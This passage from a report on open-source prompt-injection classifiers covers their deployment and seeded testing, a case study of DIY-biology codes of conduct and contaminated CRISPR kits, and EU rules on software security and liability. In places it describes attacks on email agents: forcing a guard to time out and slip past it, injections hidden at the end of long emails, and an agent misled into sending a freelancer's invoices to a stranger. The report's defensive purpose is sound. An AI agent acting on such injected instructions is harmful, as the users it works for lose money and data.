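Pinning a version stops fixes from installing automatically. In Miller and colleagues' data, projects that accepted any compatible new version would have received 70% of security patches automatically. But automatic updates also delivered the malicious LiteLLM release to its victims. For a safeguard with access to private mail, it's probably better to pin and set aside an hour a month to check for updates.

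Next, the safeguard should run beside the live system without blocking anything. It scores every input and records what it would have done, while the old protections stay in place. If an agent handles 200 inputs a day, two weeks will produce 2,800 scores. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% will flag about 28 harmless inputs, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. Reviewers can read those 28 to see whether the false alarms affect something important, such as every invoice from one supplier.

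The trial provides almost no information about recall, because at a base rate of 0.1%, those 2,800 inputs would include only about three attacks. A trial is also the best way to introduce a new version. The adopter runs the old and new versions together and reads only the inputs on which they disagree.

Before turning on blocking, the adopter has to decide what happens when the safeguard crashes. dannyliv's OpenCLAW plug-in lets the tool call proceed, while Mozilla.ai's wrapper treats an unreadable verdict as unsafe. The adopter can choose differently for different actions. The freelancer's agent could go on reading and summarising mail without a working guard, but hold every outgoing message until the freelancer approves it. A slow check should count as a crash, because otherwise an attacker could get past the guard by making it time out. The adopter should then stop the safeguard on purpose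 to see whether the agent behaves as planned.

The last step before going live is to keep a second protection, preferably one of a different kind. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of attacks and another safeguard misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of attacks get past both. If the second safeguard misses everything the first one misses, the figure stays at 10%. Two classifiers built from the same Protect AI model may miss nearly all the same attacks. A list of approved recipients, by contrast, stops the agent from sending invoices to a stranger however the attacker phrases the request, so it doesn't weaken as attackers learn new phrasings. Rebuff's developers warned users that it was "still a prototype" and could not give complete protection, and the same warning applies to every classifier discussed here.

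### Finding attacks that nobody saw

Once the safeguard is live, the obvious way to check it is to read some of the inputs it lets through. This hardly ever works. Take again the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, screening 100,000 inputs of which 100 are attacks. It flags 1,089 inputs and passes 98,911, and only 10 of those are attacks. Someone who reads 1,000 passed inputs at random will find

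1,000 × 10 / 98,911 ≈ 0.1

attacks on average. Nine times out of ten they will find none. For a 95% chance of finding even one, they would have to read about 25,600 inputs, which takes 71 hours at ten seconds each.

Now suppose recall falls to 50%, so that 50 attacks get through. A random check of 1,000 passed inputs still finds no attacks 60% of the time. The number of flagged inputs falls from 1,089 to 1,049, a drop that ordinary variation in false alarms could easily hide. Reading every flagged input would show that the attacks caught had fallen from 90 to 50, but the same could happen if there were fewer attacks.

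The number of flags is more useful for noticing false alarms. If the false positive rate doubled to 2%, the classifier would flag 2,088 inputs instead of 1,089. The malware study recommends watching this number for the same reason. Reading the passed inputs with the highest scores is better than reading a random sample, but it will miss attacks that the classifier confidently labels safe.

To measure a safeguard's recall in a running system, the adopter has to run seeded tests, deliberately sending the system a known number of attacks, called seeds, and counting how many the safeguard catches. Seeds can answer two different questions, and each question requires a different number of seeds.

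The adopter can check that the safeguard is still running by sending the same injection every day through each route the agent uses, such as email, web pages and tool results. An unchanged classifier should return the same score every time, so a different or missing score means that something around it has changed. For example, an update to the agent may have disconnected the plug-in, or someone may have lowered the maximum input length. One injection per route is enough, as long as the classifier caught it when the adopter first tried it. A second injection, placed at the end of a long email, would also show whether the classifier reads long emails to the end.

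The other question is whether the classifier still catches current attacks, and this requires new examples. Suppose its recall was 90% when the adopter installed it. Even a healthy classifier will miss about one new seed in ten, and sometimes more by chance. The adopter therefore needs an alarm level that a healthy classifier rarely reaches:

| New seeds | Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% | Chance of noticing a fall to 50% |
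|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 misses | 3% | 39% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 16 misses | 4% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 40 misses | 4% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A freelancer who writes 30 new seeds every three months will almost certainly notice a collapse but will probably miss a moderate decline. A company with more at stake should use at least 100. These figures assume that the seeds are all harmful, as hard as the original test examples, and different from one another. *Regime-Conditional Verification* reports standard errors of 3 to 7 percentage points for recall estimated from sets of 300 labelled examples. If all 300 were attacks and recall were 90%, the standard error would be under 2 points. The reported errors are probably larger because only some of the examples were harmful.

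A seed that gets through must not cause damage. It should have the form of a real attack but ask for something harmless, such as sending an empty file to an address the adopter owns. The adopter should keep a list of the seeds and leave them out of the ordinary statistics. Nobody should use illegal images as seeds.

### Planning the replacement

Every safeguard will need replacing at some point, and it's easier to plan for this before anything has gone wrong. For *Designing Abandabot*, Miller, He and colleagues interviewed 22 open-source maintainers about when the loss of a dependency matters. The maintainers' answers depended on how important its function is, how deeply it is built into the project, whether there are good alternatives, and whether outside changes will force the project to act. Losing an injection guard for an agent that sends email would matter because the guard's job is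 important and attackers keep changing their methods. The adopter can influence how deeply the guard is built in and whether there is a good alternative.

The adopter should route all calls to the safeguard through one small piece of their own code, so that only that piece has to change if the safeguard is replaced. To have an alternative ready, they can keep the test examples and the runner-up's results from the original comparison. Knowing which parts of a toolkit are in use also helps. Ben estimates that most LLM Guard users run only about four of its roughly 35 scanners, so they would have much less to replace than the whole toolkit.

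The adopter should decide in advance what will trigger a switch to an alternative safeguard. Reasonable triggers are a seeded test that reaches the alarm level, an unfixed vulnerability in code that handles text from strangers, and the end of the stated support period. If a releaser has promised support but doesn't answer a security report within a month, the adopter should start testing the alternative.

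An archive notice alone is rarely an emergency. The jailbreak detector in Piet and colleagues' study still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks after nine months without an update, so switching hastily to an untested guard could easily make things worse. An adopter of LLM Guard with a runner-up ready in July 2026 could have run it beside the old scanners for a few weeks before switching.

Some adopters will prefer to maintain a private fork. This makes sense only if someone will do the work, since a neglected fork has all the problems of the archived original. It is rarely realistic for a freelancer, and a company that chooses it should assign a named person and a budget.

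## What amateur biologists' codes of conduct achieved

People who give away a safeguard can mostly decide for themselves whether to test it, have it reviewed or maintain it. Amateur biologists had similar freedom in 2011, when they drafted two codes of conduct for themselves. This section covers what those codes have changed in the fifteen years since.

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biology is biological research outside universities and companies, in garages, kitchens and shared laboratories. Many of these amateurs have studied science. In a 2021 community survey cited by Eireiner (2025) in *Make your own laboratory*, 76% of respondents had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. However, Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* states that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training in safety and ethics.

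Unlike most professional biologists, hobbyists usually have no safety officer and no committee that must approve risky work. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) explains that the US National Institutes of Health oversees only research that receives federal money or takes place at an academic institution that does.

### The two codes of 2011

In May 2011, people from five European countries met at the London School of Economics to draft a code of conduct. In July, members of six American groups met in San Francisco and drafted another. Jason Bobe, a co-founder of the online hub DIYbio.org, convened the meetings with the researcher Todd Kuiken. Kuiken explained in Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* (2016) that they expected rules to work only if the community had developed and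 agreed on them. In 2011, the movement had one shared laboratory, Genspace in New York.

The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* has seven principles, and the *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* has ten. They share five, with small differences in wording. For example, the Europeans wrote that biotechnology "must" serve only peaceful purposes, while the Americans wrote "should". The principles differ more in whether an outsider could tell if someone had followed them:

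| | In both codes | North American only | European only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An outsider could check it** | Transparency, education, peaceful purposes | None | Community |
| **Someone must add details first** | Safety | Environment | Accountability |
| **It mostly states an attitude** | Open access | Tinkering | Modesty, respect, responsibility |

An outsider can check whether a group is transparent by looking for its published data. Under the European principle called "community," people should answer concerns honestly, so anyone can send a question and see whether they reply. "Know you don't know everything" is good advice, but nobody could show that someone had broken it.

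Both codes have the same safety principle, which reads in full "Adopt safe practices". It doesn't specify which practices, who decides or what happens to someone who ignores it. According to DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics*, nobody has formally revised either code since 2011. A community meeting in 2019 adopted a separate ethics document, but its 12 principles are written as questions, such as how to "embrace safe practices within unconventional contexts", which makes compliance even harder to check.

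### How laboratories turned the principles into rules

The codes became enforceable mainly through community laboratories, where members share space and equipment. The people who run such a laboratory can turn away anyone who ignores its rules.

BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley, has rules much more specific than the code its members helped to draft. Mehlman and colleagues report that members must take every protocol to a safety group and declare all their chemicals and biological materials in advance. They may not take human samples or inject anything, and they must keep genetically modified material in the laboratory where they made it. Projects must normally stay within Biosafety Level 1, the level for work that poses no significant risk to health or the environment. Checking whether someone has taken a protocol to the safety group is much easier than checking whether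 they have adopted "safe practices".

In December 2011 Genspace recruited an advisory board of outsiders from universities, government and industry, according to Kuiken in *DIYbio*. The board answers safety questions, reviews whether certain projects are suitable for a Level 1 laboratory and helps keep hazardous chemicals to a minimum.

A project at BioCurious shows how local rules and outside advice worked together. Some members had built a bioprinter, which deposits living cells as an inkjet printer deposits ink, and wanted to print mammalian tissue. BioCurious refused because nobody could certify that the cells were free of human pathogens and it had no Biosafety Level 2 facilities. The members then proposed using amphibian or reptile cells. The reviewer saw no danger but had no experience with such cells, so sent the question to a new service called Ask a Biosafety Expert.

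A biosafety officer replied on 28 January 2013 that Level 1 was adequate, but that members should wear gloves if they isolated the cells themselves instead of buying them, because they could get skin infections from the animals. The officer also advised them to disinfect the printer with diluted bleach for at least ten minutes.

BioCurious might have made the same rules without the 2011 code, since people who share a laboratory have their own reasons for wanting to know what bacteria others are growing there. The code may have helped the founders of new laboratories agree that safety was their job, but nobody seems to have compared laboratories that adopted it with those that didn't.

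### Ask a Biosafety Expert

Bobe announced the service on 17 January 2013, after more than a year of preparation. Anyone could submit a question, and volunteer professionals would discuss it and publish an answer. *Ask a Biosafety Expert* (Bobe, 2013), a discussion thread that continued into 2014, describes the service's progress. The service began with three experts, spent much of its first six months on procedures and had a small backlog by July. Bobe then recruited at a conference of biosafety professionals, and by February 2014 there were 14 volunteers. On 25 March, Bobe reported that they had answered six questions in the previous few weeks and cleared much of the backlog.

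The answers went into a public database, but the service doesn't seem to have published a total. Six answers in a few weeks from 14 people is slow compared with an internet forum. But the experts met to discuss each question, and a wrong answer could have made someone ill.

DIYbio.org's history of the service, also called *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, lists grants from the Woodrow Wilson Center's Synthetic Biology Project and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, but the experts were unpaid.

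The experts often had to advise people whose workspaces they knew little about. The notice on the closed *Ask a Biosafety Expert* page acknowledges this and adds that "context matters a lot". Bobe had expected the problem, writing in the first week that a biosafety officer normally works near the scientists and can see what they are doing. He suggested that some questions might need photographs.

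The service was still open in March 2016, when Kuiken recommended it. Mehlman and colleagues report that it later closed because of the cost of liability insurance. The closure notice doesn't mention insurance, but it invites foundations interested in funding such a programme to get in touch. After the closure, members of community laboratories could still ask their own safety committees, but people working alone at home had almost nowhere left to ask.

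### What the $706,750 grant produced

Open Philanthropy's *Genspace — DIYbio Labs Project* describes a much larger effort, which began with a grant awarded in May 2017. Open Philanthropy recommended $706,750 over three years for biosafety in DIY laboratories, $454,025 for Genspace and $252,725 for North Carolina State University, where Kuiken worked. Kuiken and Dan Grushkin of Genspace planned to visit laboratories to find out what people were doing. They also planned to place three early-career biosafety officers in three laboratories for a year and have them help write a manual. Open Philanthropy knew of no existing safety guidance for such laboratories.

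The grant paid for a boot camp in Baltimore on 25–27 August 2019, where professional biosafety officers taught people from community laboratories around the world, according to BUGSS's *Checking Ourselves Before Wrecking Ourselves*. The grant also paid for a biosafety handbook of about 250 pages, released in October 2020. There seems to be no public report on whether the three officers were ever placed.

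The handbook supplies much of the detail missing from the codes. It advises each laboratory to appoint someone to screen projects, who can consult a committee and outside experts, and to write down in advance how it will ban a member. But it gives no specific advice on newer gene-editing methods, because American agencies had published none to draw on. Genspace's *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook Portal* calls the document a beta version and leaves its upkeep to a body that community members were supposed to create later.

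Volunteers used the handbook before it was finished. In early 2020 thousands of people joined Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform, to work on tests and treatments for COVID-19. Some proposed collecting samples that might have brought the virus into their workspaces. On 11 March, JOGL's chief executive suggested a biosafety board, and by early April its ten members had published 15 pages of guidelines that drew heavily on the draft handbook. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) says the board worked this quickly partly because most members already knew one another from earlier safety projects, many of which had outside funding.

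### Advice without the power to refuse

The JOGL board had to decide whether to require approval for projects or only give advice. Most members preferred only to advise. Some thought volunteers would leave if they needed permission, and others thought the board had no legitimate authority over anyone. Requiring approval would also have meant creating procedures for violations and appeals. Members also feared being held liable if a project they had approved hurt someone.

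JOGL offered small grants, and applicants had to tick a box agreeing to follow the guidelines. Wexler and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on projects. All eight who had received grants knew about the guidelines, compared with one of the other four. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that tying the guidelines to money made people notice them.

None of the 12 mentioned using the guidelines. Some were writing software or teaching, so the guidelines didn't apply. Most projects also never reached a stage where biosafety mattered, and experienced biologists led several of those that did. One board member thought everyone who needed the guidelines already knew what was in them.

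The guidelines may have mattered more when the group RaDVaC asked about joining in late 2020. It had published instructions for a COVID-19 vaccine that people could make and give themselves, while the guidelines ruled out human testing without approval. The board was inactive by then, so nobody formally reviewed the project. After an informal call, RaDVaC stopped taking part. One person recalled that JOGL had "shut down" RaDVaC, and another that JOGL hadn't gone along with the group but hadn't removed it. Two interviewees thought that agreeing on written limits beforehand had made it possible to say no.

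### The contaminated gene-editing kits

The clearest parallel to a released safeguard is a home gene-editing kit that strangers bought online. Josiah Zayner, founder of the Californian company The Odin, crowdfunded its production in late 2015. The kit cost about $150 and used CRISPR, a technique for changing chosen parts of an organism's DNA. Buyers received live *E. coli* bacteria and edited one gene so that the bacteria could survive an antibiotic.

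In March 2016, Kuiken criticised the campaign, whose video showed dishes of bacteria next to food in a refrigerator, and wrote that it did not seem to comply with the DIYbio code. The code's line "Adopt safe practices" was specific enough to support a complaint, but The Odin didn't need anyone's permission to sell the kits and went ahead. In Scientific American's *Mail-Order CRISPR Kits Allow Absolutely Anyone to Hack DNA*, a buyer describes putting the bacteria in the fridge beside eggs and cheese. When a roommate asked whether they would get sick, the buyer answered that the label said "non-pathogenic".

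On 24 March 2017 the Bavarian health and food safety authority announced that it had found other bacteria in two kits. *Risk related to the use of 'do-it-yourself' CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017), a risk assessment by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, names them as *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, *Enterobacter* and *Enterococcus faecalis*. All three can live harmlessly in the human gut but can also cause severe infections, especially in hospitals. Some of the bacteria in the kits were resistant to several antibiotics.

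ECDC rated the risk of infection as low for healthy users, though possibly higher for people with weak immune systems. It rated the risk to the public as very low, partly because few contaminated kits seemed to be in circulation. EMBL's *DIY Biology kits* reports that no one was thought to have been harmed.

CIDRAP's *ECDC says risk from contaminated CRISPR kits low* (2017) reported that Germany then halted all imports of the kit. ECDC at first wrote that Germany had "prohibited" importing it, but changed this to "restricted" in October 2017. Germans couldn't legally have done the experiment at home even with a clean kit, because under a 1990 law, genetic engineering outside a licensed facility can bring a fine of up to €50,000 or three years in prison, according to Kolodziejczyk and Malone (2018).

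The Odin replied that the contamination could have happened any time between shipping and analysis, but acknowledged that the kit had no expiry date (Chardronnet, *Germany launches a legal battle against the DIYbio CRISPR-Cas9 kit*, 2017). The company's own test found only *E. coli*. That test reads one short region of bacterial DNA, and the DIY biologist Patrik D'haeseleer pointed out that it identifies only the dominant species in a sample. Wolfgang Nellen, who was also investigating the kits, suspected that the company had tested its stock instead of the bacteria it had shipped. Nobody could trace a faulty batch because the kits had no batch numbers.

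### The dispute over the samples

Several European DIY biologists checked for themselves by sending three samples to EMBL, a European research laboratory independent of both the company and the German government. One of them describes the results in ukitel (2017), *Were the DIY CRISPR kits contaminated?* Only one sample still grew. Of the DNA fragments from its bacteria, 30% matched *E. coli* and 83% matched a species of *Enterobacter*. The group concluded that the bacteria were probably *Enterobacter*, with the *E. coli* matches coming from DNA the two share.

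Nathan McCorkle objected that the samples had been badly stored for months and compared the test to looking for beef in a rotten hamburger. A fresh kit would have been better evidence. D'haeseleer suggested that heat during transport or storage might have killed the *E. coli* and left a few hardier contaminants to multiply. The group itself warned that it couldn't guarantee proper storage and that one sample might be a fluke.

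Nellen knew of at least four samples, bought independently, in which tests had found *Enterobacter* and *Klebsiella* but no *E. coli*. Even if 47% of all kits were contaminated, the chance that four kits chosen at random would all be contaminated is only about 5% (0.47⁴), so a rare accident would be an unlikely explanation. But these kits weren't chosen at random. They had all gone to Europe, perhaps from the same batch or through the same hot warehouse, and people may have been more likely to mention a bad result than a good one. The tests make a repeated problem likely, but they don't show whether it began in production or in the post.

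That difference hardly matters to buyers. A seller who mails live bacteria should expect some parcels to sit in hot warehouses. ukitel suggested expiry dates, airtight vials and a built-in check to show whether a kit was still usable. D'haeseleer suggested numbered batches, each with a certificate stating its contamination level.

The volunteers cited the DIYbio code as a reason for investigating, and they published their DNA data for anyone to analyse, while the Bavarian authority withheld its raw data until it could publish in a journal. Nellen complained that The Odin had never published his group's critical comments on its website. The code therefore had some influence on people who already cared about it, but gave them no way to make the seller respond.

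Zayner joined the discussion in February 2018, almost a year after the announcement. He wrote that contamination can happen to any supplier, and that the company had since changed its premises, shipping, bacteria and DNA. He also offered Nellen a refund. By then the government had dealt with the imports. Rüdiger Trojok, one of the volunteers, and Vladimir Benes, who runs the EMBL facility that did the sequencing, both thought banning the kit had been right.

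### Few accidents, several explanations

*Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (Sundaram, 2021) argues that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to ignore how much the laboratories already regulate themselves. It also asks whether unregulated work has to be unsafe, and whether official oversight necessarily makes it safer. The rules at BioCurious and the advisers at Genspace support this argument, as do Mehlman and colleagues, who found no reports of dangerous lapses in community laboratories and judged self-regulation adequate for now.

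They are much less confident about people who work alone. The community can punish someone only by excluding them from its laboratories and events, which has little effect on someone who uses neither. They also note that comparable hobbies, such as amateur rocketry, drones and ham radio, don't rely entirely on self-regulation.

Research on DIY biology has the same gap. Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany, recruited mostly through events, laboratories and referrals, and warns that people working independently or at home may be underrepresented. Studies that find responsible attitudes may therefore describe the people the codes were most likely to reach.

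The small number of known accidents is weak evidence that the codes worked, because the work may have been safe without them. Most community laboratories allow only Level 1 experiments. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris argued in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) that the public debate overestimated what amateurs could do, and Kuiken reported in 2016 that few seemed to be using CRISPR.

A clean safety record can prove little about whether the codes worked, as some rough arithmetic shows. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a count of 64 community laboratories. Suppose each had operated for ten years, for a total of 640 laboratory-years, and that without codes there would be one serious accident in every 500 laboratory-years. The expected number of accidents would be 1.28, and the chance of having none would be e^−1.28, or 28%. If the codes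 halved the risk, that chance would be 53%, so a clean record would be about twice as likely as if the codes did nothing. If the original risk were one accident in 5,000 laboratory-years, the two chances would be 88% and 94%, and a clean record would be almost no evidence that the codes worked.

Some accidents may also go unrecorded. Nobody has to report a mild infection from a home experiment, and the sick person may not know where it came from. Buyers could not easily tell that the kits were contaminated, and a government laboratory discovered the problem by testing some.

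The Public Health Agency of Canada hosted national meetings of DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020, and Eireiner describes a lasting relationship between the regulator and the communities. DIY biologists in Canada talk openly about their home laboratories, while some in Britain and Germany avoid the subject. Those in Germany can also have trouble finding the right official to ask. It seems plausible that people who aren't afraid of the regulator will ask for advice sooner, but Eireiner studied how communities form and did not measure whether Canadian laboratories are safer.

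### What carries over to released classifiers

At a community laboratory, someone can stop a dangerous project before it starts. A developer can train a classifier at home and upload it without any such check, though a model hub could in principle add one.

The risks also fall on different people. Someone who mishandles bacteria in a shared laboratory is among the first to be exposed, along with people they know, so they have a selfish reason to follow the rules. When an injection classifier misses an attack, the freelancer loses the invoices and the developer may never hear about it. In this respect, a developer who releases a safeguard is more like The Odin than a member of BioCurious, and the codes had much less effect on The Odin.

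Jefferson and colleagues report that most DIY biologists work in shared laboratories, so rules that apply only there still cover most of them. Most independent safeguard developers work alone, so under a code like those of 2011 they would be in the same position as DIY biologists who experiment at home, for whom there is the least evidence that the codes had any effect.

Checking a safeguard is easier than checking a kit, however. A file doesn't spoil in the post. Two people can confirm in a minute that they have the same classifier by comparing hashes, whereas the argument over whether old samples were still valid could have lasted months. Anyone with a copy can also repeat a published test without a sequencing laboratory.

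The Odin's mistakes have close equivalents in software. A seller who tests the stock but not the shipped bacteria is like a developer who reports scores for one version and uploads another. The batch certificate D'haeseleer wanted would correspond to test results tied to the fingerprint of a particular release. Users who rely on "non-pathogenic" on a box or "99.9% accurate" on a model card are trusting a test they haven't seen.

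An advice service for releasers and adopters could improve on the biologists' version in one way, because people could send the safeguard itself with their question. The experts still wouldn't know what was in the adopter's inbox or what the agent was allowed to do, so the service should ask for sample inputs and a list of permissions from the start. It should also find out what liability insurance costs before recruiting anyone.

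Rules for classifiers would need revising more often than rules for bacteria. A harmless strain of bacteria will probably still be harmless in ten years if nobody contaminates it, but a list of approved classifiers could be out of date within months because attackers keep changing their methods.

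## Who can make these norms hold

The amateur biologists' codes worked best where somebody could keep people out of a laboratory. A safeguard usually reaches many users only through a model hub, a framework or a company's product. The people who run these can set conditions before they include a safeguard, and European law now imposes some conditions on companies.

### Model hubs

Hugging Face can delete a repository, attach a warning to it or drop it from the trending list, and every visitor sees the result at once. It uses this power mainly against malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file whenever someone changes a repository and warns users about unsafe ones. A missing badge doesn't mean a file has passed, because the scan may be pending or may have failed. The documentation also lists separate scans for Pickle files and leaked passwords,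 and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog.

Releasers can protect their accounts with two-factor authentication and sign their changes with a cryptographic key, but whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have done both. Checking every publisher's identity documents would deter some impostors but also drive away honest developers who use pseudonyms. It would be easier to compare each new model card with existing ones and have a person review near-copies. The hub could also keep new repositories off the trending list for a few days, which would do little harm to genuine projects.

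None of the security tools described in Hugging Face's documentation checks whether a classifier catches attacks or whether anyone still maintains it. The hub could ask people who release safety classifiers when support will end, and show a notice once that date passes. Model cards usually name the parent model, so the hub could also show Protect AI's archive notice on the pages of models built from that company's classifier.

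A hub's rules apply only on its own site. Agent Guard is also on PyPI, and the Falcons AI nudity detector is also on Replicate, so a hub with strict rules might lose releasers to one with no rules. European law also puts little pressure on hubs. Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it commercially.

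### Framework authors

Framework maintainers can choose a classifier for developers who would never have chosen one themselves. LangChain's maintainers changed the classifier behind its injection checker by accepting a single proposal. They could just as easily have asked for outside test results first, and a releaser who wanted its classifier to be the default would have had a strong reason to supply them.

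A framework could also have no default and make each developer name a classifier. Naming one takes a single line of code, but some developers would probably skip the guard altogether. A better compromise may be to keep a default and have the program print the classifier's name, version and end-of-support date at startup. Developers who have pinned an old version of the framework won't see the message, and the framework's maintainers can't reach developers who don't use it.

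Switching classifiers would be easier if they all accepted inputs and returned scores in the same way. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of over 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco. It found that safety tools often duplicate each other and don't work together, which makes them more expensive to use. It also notes that where regulation is unsettled, developers often adopt safety measures mainly to protect their reputations. This gives the developers of a well-known framework more reason to be careful than a pseudonymous developer who can start again under another name.

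### Foundations

The Open Source Security Foundation gives lone developers useful free resources, including its badge questionnaire, Scorecard and a specification for signing models, but these don't come with people to retrain a classifier or answer its bug reports.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) comes closer to doing that. The non-profit began in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, and its founders include Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. ROOST's *Project Roles* describes the support hosted projects receive, including code hosting, introductions to experts and companies, and some engineering work. ROOST can also replace a maintainer who becomes inactive, an assurance that a lone developer can't offer adopters.

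For gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST helped OpenAI find out what developers needed, tested the models and worked on the documentation. It also started the ROOST Model Community, where people share test results and advice on using open safety models. The community includes classifiers from Roblox, Musubi and Zentropi. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* adds Mistral's classifier and a suicide-prevention guardrail from the research institute Mila. All of these come from organisations. A lone developer can more easily get a tool onto ROOST's list of open safety tools, which takes suggestions from anyone, but being listed is not evidence that a tool works.

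In November 2026 ROOST also launched independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material. The research could be especially valuable because small releasers and adopters can't lawfully collect the images they would need to test these tools.

ROOST might adopt an orphaned safeguard, but it has made no general promise to do so. In *Releasing and consuming open source*, Bertucio de Hollembeak invites anyone who wants to release safety technology, or donate it to ROOST, to get in touch. She explains that code published only for inspection needs no upkeep, while a tool meant to benefit everyone needs maintenance, user feedback and an active community. An orphaned injection classifier needs all three, but arrives without the people who know how it works. ROOST's main tools help online platforms review content and investigate abuse, so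 a guard for email agents may not fit its plans. OpenSSF doesn't seem to offer a service for taking over orphaned tools either. A releaser who hopes for a foundation's help should therefore ask while someone is still available to hand over the work.

### Large adopters and funders

A large company can refuse to install a safeguard that lacks published test counts or a security contact. This works well on a supplier who wants the company's business. An unpaid developer gains nothing from another big user and may ignore the request, so the company should also offer money or staff time.

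Upkeep can be cheap when adopters share it. Suppose keeping a classifier current takes one day a week at $600 a day, or $31,200 a year. Split among 20 companies, that is $1,560 each. But each company is better off if the other 19 pay. Technology companies used OpenSSL for years and began paying for its development only after the Heartbleed bug.

Funders also tend to pay for projects they have heard of, and they may not know about a classifier several layers down in other people's software. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, European authorities can ask manufacturers for their software bills of materials to find out which free components the EU depends on. The results could help funders find neglected projects, but manufacturers only have to list their direct dependencies, so the lists may leave out projects further down.

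### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Act came into force in December 2024, but most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting in their products, including older ones, with a first warning within 24 hours. The other requirements will cover a product on sale before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that.

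For free software, what matters most is whether someone supplies it commercially. Taking donations without meaning to make a profit doesn't count, and neither does publishing regular releases. The European Commission adopted guidance on these rules in July 2026. It isn't binding, but it is the best available indication of how the Commission reads the Act. The main cases, based on the Act and on the guidance as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), are:

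| Who publishes the safeguard | Terms | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | Free, with a donation link | Outside it |
| An individual | Free version alongside a paid one | Free version outside it, paid version covered in full |
| A company | Free version alongside a paid one | Light duties for the free version, full duties for the paid one |
| A foundation | Free, with lasting support for software that businesses use | Light duties |
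| Anyone | Free, but users must hand over personal data for unrelated purposes | Usually full duties |

On this reading, dannyliv has no duties under the Act for giving Agent Guard away. Falcons AI's position is harder to work out, because the Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and it isn't obvious how that definition applies to a model with public weights and private training images.

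The Act places the light duties on what it calls open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, not an individual, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where it helps develop the software, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules. ROOST looks like a steward for the tools it hosts, though the category is new. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that many questions about stewards' responsibilities remain.

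The manufacturer, here a company that sells software containing the free classifier, has the heavier duties. It must exercise due diligence so that the classifier doesn't compromise the product's security. The Act suggests four ways to do this: checking for the CE mark that shows a component conforms to EU rules, reviewing its history of security updates, searching databases of known vulnerabilities, and running extra security tests. A volunteer's classifier won't normally have a CE mark, and the update history and databases wouldn't reveal its most important fault, which is that it misses 98% of attacks in emails. Only the extra tests are likely to find that fault.

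After the sale, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product, including free components. This duty lasts a minimum of five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in the classifier, it must tell the maintainer, fix its own product and share any fix it has written. If the releaser stops maintaining the classifier, the work therefore passes to every manufacturer that uses it. If twenty manufacturers would each have to repair it alone, they have a much better reason to pay $1,560 towards shared upkeep. But every classifier misses some attacks, and it is unclear how low its recall must fall before the law treats this as a vulnerability.

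The Commission can also create voluntary security attestations for free software, and companies that use a component could pay to have it attested. If the Commission creates them, assessors should have to measure a classifier's recall. Otherwise a classifier could earn an attestation for the quality of its code alone.

The Act also leaves a gap for agents, because it covers software that people install but usually not software that runs only on a provider's servers. So a company could have to check a classifier in an agent it sells for laptops, but not the same classifier in an agent that customers use through a browser.

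### Who pays for the damage

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates security before and after a sale, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. According to the European Parliament, the directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product whether people install it or use it online, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris.

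The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) warns that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. If a company builds a volunteer's classifier into a product it sells, the company is liable for damage the classifier's defects cause, and the volunteer is not. But a business that sells a defective classifier as a component can be liable alongside the maker of the final product, as heise online's *Software providers beware* explains.

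The directive covers fewer losses than its reputation suggests. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses, leaked secrets or damage to data they use for work. Those exclusions cover most of the obvious harms from prompt injection, so a freelancer whose agent sends ten invoices to a stranger would get nothing.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the official text of the same law, also allows national claims based on contract or fault. A volunteer who is exempt from strict liability could therefore still face a negligence claim in some countries, but the claimant would have to show fault and overcome the licence's "as is" terms where those are valid.

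### The AI Act and American law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they have high-risk uses such as hiring, involve prohibited practices or fall under certain transparency duties. The provider of a high-risk system normally needs a written agreement with its component suppliers about what information they will give it. People who publish free components don't have to sign one, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Lawmakers only encouraged them to supply documentation such as model cards. A company that puts a volunteer's classifier into a hiring system must therefore find out for itself anything the volunteer hasn't documented.

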